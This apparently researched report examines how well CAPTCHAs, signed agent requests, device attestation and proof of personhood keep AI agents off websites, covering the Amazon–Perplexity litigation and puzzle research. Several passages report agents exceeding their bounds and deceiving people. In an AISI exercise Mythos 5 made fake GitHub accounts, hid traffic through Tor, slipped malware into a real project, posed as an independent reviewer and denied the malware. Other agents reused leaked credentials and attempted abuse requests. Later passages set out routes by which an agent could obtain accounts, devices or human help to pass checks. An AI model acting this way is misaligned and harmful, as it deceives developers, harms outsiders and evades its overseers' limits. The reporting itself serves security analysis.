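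A notice on PyPI's sign-up page might not have stopped the model. The researchers put their line into the technical output of the model's tools, which may influence it more than website text does, and they tested it on one model at a few points in one run. An agent whose operator wants to attack a real site would have no reason to heed such a notice. But for an agent that tries to stay within its task, as Comet did when it refused to log in, evidence that a site is real and off limits may matter more than the difficulty of the puzzle.

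### False identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run.

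In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malware into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It had wrongly identified the project as connected to the exercise. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which left the model little or no chance of succeeding within the rules.

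The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks and created several accounts by hiding where its connection came from. The Record describes this as bypassing bot detection, which does not necessarily mean that the agent solved any puzzles. It used one account to propose a change to the project's code, with malware hidden inside what looked like an ordinary bug fix, and another to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked and approved the change.

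People stopped the attack. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied this and used its second account to contradict him, but the maintainer refused the code. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026).

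AISI's security team then noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and shut down all the runs within an hour. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) maintains that the incident caused no real-world harm. It had earlier conceded that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that the outcome had depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

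AISI's technical report mentions CAPTCHAs, but the shorter *Incident Report* doesn't. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol got past four CAPTCHAs while registering accounts with six providers of network services. The attack it was preparing failed because of how it had set up its server. iTnews mentions the CAPTCHAs only briefly, and they received much less attention than Mythos 5's trouble with crocodiles.

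Some agents didn't have to pass a sign-up check. One Mythos 5 agent left the login details of its GitHub account in a public place for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access code that another company's agent had left exposed. Because a sign-up check applies only to whoever opens the account, one agent's hours of work on a CAPTCHA could serve many others.

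PyPI and GitHub both admitted the agent, and the defences that stopped its code did not depend on knowing whether the author was human. PyPI's software took about an hour to remove the package, which ran on 15 computers in that time. The GitHub maintainer reviewed the code before deciding whether to accept it, so the malware never entered the project, although Demir did run it in an isolated environment to see what it would do.

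### Cases that nobody counts

In both tests, the testers had told the agents to break into something and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5, a related model on general release, would have stopped the PyPI attack. An ordinary customer's agent would be less likely to behave like this, but the filters are meant to stop attacks and wouldn't make a CAPTCHA harder to solve.

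Newer models may also be less likely to try. In simulated versions of an exercise that had no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for both its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5. These figures measure how often a model tries to attack outsiders, not how well it would do at the sign-up page.

The way these cases were found makes them a poor guide to how often CAPTCHAs work. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An agent that failed a CAPTCHA and gave up would have done no damage, so it wouldn't be on that list. Calculating a pass rate would require counting every agent that met a CAPTCHA, including those that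 gave up.

Press coverage adds less evidence than the number of articles suggests. The stories about Mythos 5 and hCaptcha all go back to one transcript of one run, and several repeat other outlets (Schneier quotes Gizmodo, Capelouto relays TechCrunch, and InternetUA cites another Ukrainian outlet). The press also under-reports agents that pass easily, because a solved CAPTCHA is rarely news unless the agent says something funny while solving it.

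Not all attacks go through a sign-up page. In the two other incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, its models got into real companies' systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords and reading credentials from an exposed page. Anthropic doesn't mention the models creating an account in either case, and a CAPTCHA on a registration form would have made no difference.

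## What can sites ask for instead of proof of humanity?

Shops have a reason to let AI agents in, because an agent may be buying for a customer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible agent partners, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Two months earlier, Amazon had told AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away through robots.txt, a file of instructions that bots can ignore. It was also testing its own feature, Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites.

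Suppose a shop wants to serve a person buying shoes and an AI assistant buying shoes for its owner, but wants to keep out a scalper's bot and a worker hired to open fake accounts. A CAPTCHA can't make this distinction, because even a perfect test for humanity would admit the worker and block the assistant. The shop needs to know something else, such as who runs the software, what device it runs on or whether a real customer is behind it.

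| Scheme | What the site learns | Who vouches for it | Effect on an agent without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whose key signed the request | The agent's operator | Easy to block if it signs, no effect if it doesn't |
| Private Access Tokens | A genuine device asked for access | The device's maker | Can pass on its owner's device |
| World ID | Somebody used an enrolled person's credential | World, which enrols people | Can pass with its owner's credential, but one person can't open many accounts |

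### How an agent signs its requests

An agent that wants sites to recognise it can put its name in the user agent, or its operator can publish the network addresses it uses. But anyone can copy a name, and customers of a cloud company may share or inherit its addresses. Web Bot Auth uses a digital signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

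1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, keeps a copy for later requests, and uses it to verify the signature.
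4. The site applies its own rule to that operator. It might admit the agent, limit it to ten pages a minute or block it.

A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's private key signed the request, so another bot can't pose as that operator just by copying its name. A bot that captures a signed request can still reuse the signature until it expires, and can use it for any page on the same site if the signature covers only the minimum required. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and suggest that agents also sign the address of the page they want. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare already verifies these signatures for its customers and recommends that they expire after about one minute.

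The standard is still a draft as of September 2026, although a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the September text, and an Amazon employee co-wrote a companion draft on a registry of agents.

### Agents that don't sign

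Web Bot Auth identifies only agents whose operators want to be identified. An agent without permission can leave its requests unsigned, as people's browsers do. Meunier and Major state that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, including whether it is a person or a program. The site then has to recognise the agent by its fingerprint and behaviour.

A valid signature also doesn't show that an agent is harmless or has permission. A blocked operator can publish a new key at a new address and start again. A site could admit only signed agents it already knows, but the others could stop signing and try to pass as people.

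Signing may also be against an operator's interests. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. A signature would have made blocking more reliable. Operators are more likely to sign where sites reward them for it, for example with fewer CAPTCHAs.

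Web Bot Auth can still indirectly help a site deal with unwanted agents. If the agents a site welcomes sign their requests, the site can block other visitors that look automated and lose fewer sales as a result of the blocking.

Signing works better for agents that run on their operators' servers than for those that run on their users' computers. A browser on a user's laptop sends its own requests, so the operator would have to either put a key on the laptop, where the user might copy it, or sign every request remotely. The standard also doesn't cover delegation, which is proof that a particular user told the agent to act. A shop could verify that an order came from a certain company's agent without knowing whether the user had approved it.

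### A device that vouches for its user

Sites can ask for attestation, a kind of proof in which the maker of a visitor's device vouches for the device. Apple introduced one form of it, Private Access Tokens, on iPhones and Macs in 2022. When a site requests a token, the device uses a key stored in its hardware to prove to Apple that it is genuine. Apple then vouches for the device to an issuer, such as Cloudflare, which signs the token. The device passes the token to the site, usually without the visitor noticing.

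The scheme is designed so that Apple knows the device but not the website, while the issuer doesn't learn which device asked. The issuer also signs the token without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature. In simplified form, the token is a number m, and the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a private key d. The device picks a random number r and sends the issuer

m · rᵉ (mod N)

The issuer raises this to the power d. The keys are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then d gives back the same number, so the result is

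mᵈ · r (mod N)

The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The issuer saw only m disguised by r, so it couldn't match the token to the request even if it compared records with the site.

The token shows that a genuine device asked for access, but not whether a person was using it. An agent that controls the browser on its owner's Mac could therefore present the same token as its owner. An agent on a rented server has no such device, but its operator could buy phones and run agents on them.

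The cost would depend on how many tokens each phone can get. Suppose a used phone costs $200 and works for a year. At 1,000 tokens a day, every 1,000 tokens would cost about 55 cents, less than 2Captcha charges for 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs. At 100 a day, they would cost about $5.50. As with established profiles, attestation deters bulk abuse only if the company that vouches for the device limits how often it does so.

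### One credential per person

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to show that a different human being is behind each account. The best known is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. To enrol, a person looks into a device called an Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the patterns into a code. World ID compares the code with those of people already enrolled, so that nobody can enrol twice. The person's phone then holds a secret that serves as the credential.

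When a site asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the secret belongs to someone on the list without revealing who. It also sends a number computed from the secret and the name of the site or the action. The same person produces the same number each time, so the site can detect a second account, but two sites can't match their numbers to learn that they share a visitor.

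World ID shows that a credential belongs to a person who enrolled, but that person may not be the one using the site. The owner could unlock the credential for an agent or sell access to it to a stranger. World can compare the user's face with a picture taken at enrolment, which makes a sold credential harder to use. But the seller could still pass the face check and then let the buyer's agent take over.

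Even so, limiting each person to one account could make mass registration much more expensive. At 2Captcha's prices, solving CAPTCHAs for 10,000 accounts costs less than $30. If a site allowed one account per World ID and people rented out their credentials for a hypothetical $5 each, those accounts would cost $50,000. The price might fall, since sellers could rent out the same credential again for use on other sites. The limit would hardly affect an agent that needs only one account, as the one on PyPI did, if its owner lent it a credential.

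### Whether the agent is allowed

An agent may be able to pass a check it isn't permitted to pass. Comet and Claude for Chrome refused to try in some of the tests described earlier. OpenAI designed Operator to hand control to its user when it met a CAPTCHA, but its successor, ChatGPT Agent, ticked Cloudflare's checkbox itself.

When an agent hands a CAPTCHA to its user, a person does solve it, but the agent then carries on using the site. The user is in effect doing the work of a CAPTCHA-solving service for free. Handing over CAPTCHAs limits volume, because someone has to be available for each one, but the site still can't tell whether an agent will do the rest. A handover policy also has no effect on someone who chooses an agent without one.

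A site can also forbid agents in its terms of use. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, and its lawsuit against Perplexity has tested how far American law supports such a rule. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet browser on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

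In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court reasoned that a customer's permission to enter an account did not amount to permission from Amazon.

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order and returned the case to the district court. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court's account of how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as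 a tool.

Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer could not be the only one accessing the store. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, replies that this depends on where Perplexity runs its model. Perplexity could put a less powerful model on the customer's computer, and the agent would then work without Perplexity's servers. The post adds that a company could use a customer's browser for purposes the customer never asked for, so a request coming from someone's computer doesn't prove that they directed it.

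McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and to the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon may therefore have a claim against its own customers, though it probably doesn't want to sue them.

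The appeals court refused a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The Ninth Circuit ruled only on a temporary order, so whether Perplexity broke the law is still undecided.

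Amazon can also continue to block agents by technical means, because the hacking-law ruling doesn't oblige it to admit anyone. Terms of use are unlikely to deter a criminal who uses stolen accounts. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's terms. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use those details without seeing them.

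### Exclusion, privacy and gatekeepers

Attestation and proof of personhood can exclude people as well as agents. Someone with an old phone or an unusual operating system may have no manufacturer to vouch for their device, and someone who lives far from an Orb, or doesn't want an iris scan, can't get a World ID. A site can avoid this by offering a CAPTCHA to anyone without a token. But agents can then choose the CAPTCHA too, so the scheme saves some people a puzzle without stopping agents. Requiring a token stops more agents but also locks out more people.

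Blind signatures and zero-knowledge proofs partly address the privacy objection by letting a site check a visitor without learning who it is, but they don't remove the need to trust whoever enrols people. World says it doesn't keep the iris photographs, but Kenya suspended its enrolments in 2023, and Spain's data-protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. Web Bot Auth makes agent operators less anonymous. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track them, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role.

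The largest objection concerns who decides which software may use the web. If sites required attestation, a few device makers could in effect shut out a new browser or a modified phone. A post on Educated Guesswork objects to attestation for this reason, citing Web Environment Integrity, Google's proposal to let sites check visitors' software, which it abandoned in 2023. The post also argues that if Amazon can use its terms of use to ban shopping agents and hold their makers responsible, another site could do the same to browsers with a built-in ad blocker.

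Amazon replies that delivery apps work openly with the restaurants they order from and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. But Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from ads that a rival's agent could ignore. When Amazon sued it, Perplexity said that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads than in making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025). Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in McCarthy's article that site owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more power than they should.

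In principle, Web Bot Auth gives companies like Google and Cloudflare less control over access. Any operator can publish a key without their permission, and each site decides which agents to admit. But many sites may leave that decision to the company that protects their traffic, so a small developer with a valid signature could still need Cloudflare to approve its agent.

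## Can the defences keep agents out as models improve?

hCaptcha (2026) argued in February that its puzzles would keep working as AI improved. The company wrote that vision-language models still differ from people in many small ways, and that it expects these differences to remain useful "for years to come". No single puzzle has to last that long, because hCaptcha changes or discards a puzzle when bots begin to solve it. The company therefore only has to find new differences faster than attackers can close them.

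The United Nations University (UNU) built a program that passed reCAPTCHA's image grids and Turnstile on its own websites, though sometimes only after several attempts. In *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*, UNU concludes that ordinary AI models on a single laptop can defeat the CAPTCHAs that protect most of the internet.

### How hard a puzzle can get

A provider can make a puzzle harder only as long as people can still solve it, and many people already struggle. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with the fastest attacks in earlier research.

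| CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' time | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds | no figure | 5.3 seconds | 96% |

The programs attacked different examples of these puzzles, so the comparison is rough. The text figures also understate people's ability, because they measure how often people typed the same answer to the same image. Agreement rose to between 73% and 93% when the researchers ignored capitalisation. Even so, by 2023 specialised software was already at least as accurate as people on most of these puzzles.

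Switching hCaptcha from its easy to its difficult setting cut people's accuracy from 81.4% to 70.6%. In the 2026 test of solving services, a similar change hurt 2Captcha much more but left its one competitor unaffected. Harder puzzles therefore hurt customers, though they can hurt some attackers more.

Older people took longer to solve CAPTCHAs, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 3.6 seconds over 40 years. People also took about 27% longer on average when solving a CAPTCHA to create an account than when they knew they were testing CAPTCHAs. Laboratory figures may therefore understate how hard puzzles are on a real sign-up page.

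Some people give up on CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started left before the end, although they were paid. Each person faced up to ten CAPTCHAs, and no group did the same tasks without them, so the 30% dropout rate isn't a measure of how many customers a single CAPTCHA would drive away. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) reports that people who failed at the first attempt often left the page. UNU cites a 2011 case in which a sign-up form's completion rate rose from 48% to 64% after the site replaced its CAPTCHA with hidden checks, but that was one form on one site.

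W3C, which sets many web standards, warns in its *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"* that most CAPTCHAs block people who are blind or deaf, have low vision, or have a cognitive disability such as dyslexia. Sites usually offer blind visitors a recording instead, but recordings now barely separate people from machines. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs in current use. People passed 61.9% of the time at the first attempt, while two types of AI solver averaged 42% and 50%. By the 2003 formula, telling people from these solvers reliably would take more rounds than visitors would tolerate. Since any visitor can ask for the recording, a site that offers one can't gain much by making its picture puzzles harder.

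### Illusions and motion

Designers can look for things that people notice at a glance and models miss, instead of making puzzles harder for everyone. In *IllusionCAPTCHA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025) hid familiar words and objects inside generated pictures of other scenes, such as a forest. The visitor chooses the right description from four. Twenty of 23 people passed at the first attempt, compared with seven of 23 on ordinary image puzzles. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro never passed because they always chose the decoy, a long description of the visible scene.

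The design has a weakness that those two models didn't exploit. All three wrong answers describe the visible scene, so an attacker who knows this could look for the answer that doesn't. The 2003 definition requires a CAPTCHA to withstand attackers who know how it works.

The illusion itself may not keep agents out for long either. Four months later, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 112 pictures made by a similar method. When the researchers simply asked what was hidden, most models found nothing, and the best found about 5% of the objects. After the researchers shrank the pictures, every model found more than 90%. The study didn't use IllusionCAPTCHA's own pictures, but it shows that a model can go from finding nothing to finding most of the objects without any improvement in the model.

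Ding, Wan and colleagues built an audio CAPTCHA from an auditory illusion, reducing speech to a few pure tones that people can still understand. All 63 participants, including some with visual impairments, passed on the first attempt, and none of the AI solvers tested passed. The study excluded attackers who train a model on such recordings, the method that beat earlier audio CAPTCHAs.

Motion-based CAPTCHAs currently show the widest gap between people and agents. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one that plays a three-second loop of moving dots. Some dots form a string of characters, an object or a person in action, while the others drift differently, so a single frame looks like noise. People picked the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. Ten models running in the Browser Use framework scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, and random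 guessing would score 16.7%. When the researchers removed the background dots, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 68%, so it could operate the page and recognise many of the shapes but couldn't separate them from the background.

One round of this puzzle wouldn't be enough to protect a site, because a bot that guesses gets in one time in six. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut that to about 0.5%, while 98.8% of people would still pass. A greater uncertainty is whether software written to track moving dots could solve the puzzle, because Zhang and colleagues tested only general agents. They say they are measuring a gap in today's agents and don't claim that it is permanent.

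*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeatable way to find such gaps. The researchers kept a new type of puzzle only if people solved more than 90% of a trial set and Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30%. On the 27 types they kept, people scored 98.8% and took 31 seconds on average, while the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, scored 5.9%. The agents' low scores partly reflect this selection, since the researchers discarded puzzle types that one of the tested models could solve. But a provider could repeat the selection for every new model, a strategy much like hCaptcha's.

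A provider can sometimes fix a puzzle that models already solve, too. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a puzzle about choosing an animal, which the best models solved more than 95% of the time, and added precise positions and hidden counting, which reduced the models' success rate to zero.

The researchers assume that tools can't help a model that misreads an image, so they treat the model's score as the upper limit for any agent built on it. The darknet rotation puzzle is a counterexample, since a short script was enough to make up for GPT-4o's misreading. To keep agents out for long, a puzzle therefore has to defeat both the model's vision and the programs it can write or run, but these studies of illusions and motion tested only vision.

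### What would verify hCaptcha's figures

hCaptcha says it regularly sees total attack volume fall by 70% to 90% on sites that adopt its Enterprise product, even where the site already had other protection. This is a vendor's claim. The company compares traffic before and after the change on its customers' sites, and it doesn't explain how it recognises an attack.

A fall of that size could have other causes. Sites tend to buy protection during a surge, which might have ended anyway, and attackers may have moved to a site without hCaptcha. Bots that pass for people may also go uncounted, so some attacks that seem to have been prevented may have gone undetected.

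In a fair test, one site would show the puzzle to a random half of its suspicious visitors over a single period. It would then count abuse in both halves, using evidence independent of the puzzle, such as reversed card payments or accounts it later had to close. An outside auditor would publish those counts with the number of people who failed the puzzle or left. Some independent evidence favours hCaptcha, since few solving services now sell solutions to its puzzles. This shows that the puzzles are harder to outsource, but it doesn't measure how much abuse they prevent.

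### Trying again

The effect of any pass rate depends on how many tries a site allows. If an agent passes each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, it fails k of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of getting in within k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Wang and colleagues use the same model to estimate how solvers fare under a retry limit.

| Who is trying | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
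|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on the 27 new puzzle types | 5.9% | 17% | 26% | 46% |
| A program guessing among six answers | 16.7% | 42% | 60% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 facing process checks | 23.8% | 56% | 74% | 93% |
| A person on reCAPTCHA's image grids in 2023 | 81% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Song and colleagues' process checks stopped Claude Opus 4.6 in about three of every four attempts. If the agent had five independent tries, it would get through at least once about three times in four. A site that allowed only one try would block far more agents, but at the human accuracy shown in the last row of the table, it would also turn away nearly one person in five.

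Delays can separate people from agents more gently. Suppose a site makes visitors wait one minute after their first failure and doubles the wait after each further failure. A person who passes 81% of the time would wait 18 seconds on average. More than half of agents with a 23.8% pass rate would get in by the third try, after waiting at most three minutes, but one in four would fail five times and wait a total of 31 minutes before a sixth try. These waits would frustrate someone watching an assistant work, but they would matter less to an operator running a thousand agents at once.

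An agent's failures on repeated tries are rarely independent. Claude Opus 4.6's 23.8% pass rate is an average over eight types of puzzle, with pass rates from 0% to 60%. Five tries give it a 74% chance of passing at least once only if the site picks a type at random for each try. If the site keeps to one type throughout a visit, the average chance falls to 61%, because the agent fails some types almost every time. A site that used only the tile puzzle, on which Opus 4.6 scored zero, would keep it out however often it tried, at least until the agent changed how it moved the tiles. By contrast, an agent that learns from its mistakes, as Claude Mythos 5 did with hCaptcha, has a better chance on each new try.

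### The cost of one admission

A retry limit works only if the site recognises a returning visitor, whether by network address, account or device. Suppose that each try costs an attacker c, and that the site blocks an address after k failures, so that the attacker has to replace it at a cost of a. If each address is good for one admission, the average cost of an admission is

c / p + a / (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

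The first part is the cost of the tries, and the attacker needs 1/p of them on average. The second is the cost of the addresses or accounts used up in those tries.

With a pass rate of 23.8% and a hypothetical price of one cent per try, the tries cost an average of 4.2 cents per admission, whatever the retry limit. If the attacker needs a $5 account rather than a cheap address, the accounts add $6.73 per admission with five tries per account, or $21 with one. Cutting the limit from five tries to one therefore roughly triples the bill for this attacker, but hardly matters to one who can get new addresses for almost nothing.

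The cost of an attempt varies widely between models. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on their new puzzles as "financially ruinous", and with GPT-5.2 they would be. Its test run cost $3,122, and its scores suggest that it attempted only a shorter set of 135 puzzles, which would mean about $390 per success. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and solved 3.2% of them, at about 39 cents per success. UNU points out that openly available models can now run on a laptop, with no fee per query and only the hardware and electricity to pay for.

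Human workers limit how much a CAPTCHA can cost an attacker. A person needs about 31 seconds to solve one of these new puzzles, so a worker earning $2 an hour (another invented figure) could solve 116 an hour, for less than two cents each. Until a model can do it for less, an attacker with money will hire people. Even a puzzle that no AI can solve would therefore cost such an attacker only cents, plus the solving service's markup.

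### What an agent can write and what it has to get

Better models will help agents much more with checks they can pass by writing code than with checks that require something they have to get from somebody else.

| What the check looks for | Can an agent produce it with code? | Does a more capable model get it more easily? |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer to a puzzle | Yes | Yes |
| Human-like clicks and typing | Mostly, given recordings of people | Yes |
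| A browser without contradictions | Mostly | Yes |
| A trusted network address | No | Only by renting, borrowing or stealing one |
| An account with years of ordinary use | No | Only by buying, borrowing or stealing one |
| A phone number or a genuine device | No | Only by buying, borrowing or stealing one |
| Money | No | Probably, by earning or stealing it |
| A human helper | No | Probably, by paying or persuading someone |

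Models have been improving on the first three rows. The experiment with established profiles illustrates the other rows. Even a weak model got past reCAPTCHA v3 when it used an account and browser with a long history, and better reasoning could not have given a new account that history.

A skilled agent can still get many of these things indirectly. If it can earn money, it can buy an aged account. It may also be able to persuade someone to help, as GPT-4 did with the worker it hired. It can also open accounts now and use them next year, though this is the slowest route and more skill won't shorten the wait.

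UNU and hCaptcha seem to disagree about how well defences based on network addresses work. UNU calls limits on each address, combined with the address's reputation, the most effective defence at present. hCaptcha reports attacks spread over millions of home internet addresses, each making one or a few abusive requests a day, which no limit per address would catch. They probably have different attackers in mind. UNU tested what a program could do on one laptop, which a limit per address can stop, while hCaptcha's customers face criminals who rent other people's connections.

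### A company's assistant, a criminal's agent and an agent on its own

A law-abiding company's shopping assistant usually has everything in the table. It can run in its owner's browser, with the owner's address, account and history, and the owner can solve a puzzle when one appears. A better model therefore makes little difference to whether a site can keep the assistant out. That depends on whether the assistant identifies itself and leaves when told to. hCaptcha offers its customers controls to block, challenge or restrict the agents it detects, and complains that some makers of browser agents hide from detection exactly as criminals do. In February 2026 it thought ordinary people still made little use of such agents. As more customers use them, a shop that blocks them will lose more sales, so shops may choose to let agents in before models improve enough to get past the defences.

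A criminal can buy or steal the same resources for an agent, and pay workers to solve whatever the model can't. A better model therefore saves the criminal at most a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA, the price of having a person solve it. That saving won't affect a ticket scalper, but it could make profitable some spam that now earns less than a solution costs. Abuse could therefore increase most on sites with the least valuable pages.

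Criminals may not need their own software either. In October 2025 hCaptcha, which sells protection against AI agents, tested agents on 20 common forms of abuse, including opening multiple accounts and testing stolen cards. According to its *Attack Prevention* blog, the agents attempted nearly every malicious request. Not every product complies in every test, as Comet's refusal to fill in login forms shows, but a criminal needs only one that does. The most expensive part of the attack is then the supply of accounts and addresses, and a site can raise that cost by closing bad accounts quickly, whether a person or an agent solved the CAPTCHA.

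An agent acting without anyone's support starts with no money, phone or aged account. It also has nobody to solve puzzles for it, so a puzzle that people can solve but models can't could stop it. For the same reason, it gains the most when models get better at puzzles. Mythos 5 spent hours getting an account on PyPI, and a model that solved hCaptcha's puzzles immediately would save the part of that time spent on them.

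An agent would still lack a phone number. It could try to earn money, but paid work online usually requires an account and somewhere to receive the payment, and both involve further checks. It could also steal a login to an account, which can have years of history. Or it could look for a service that requires less, as Mythos 5 did when it found an email provider that didn't require a number.
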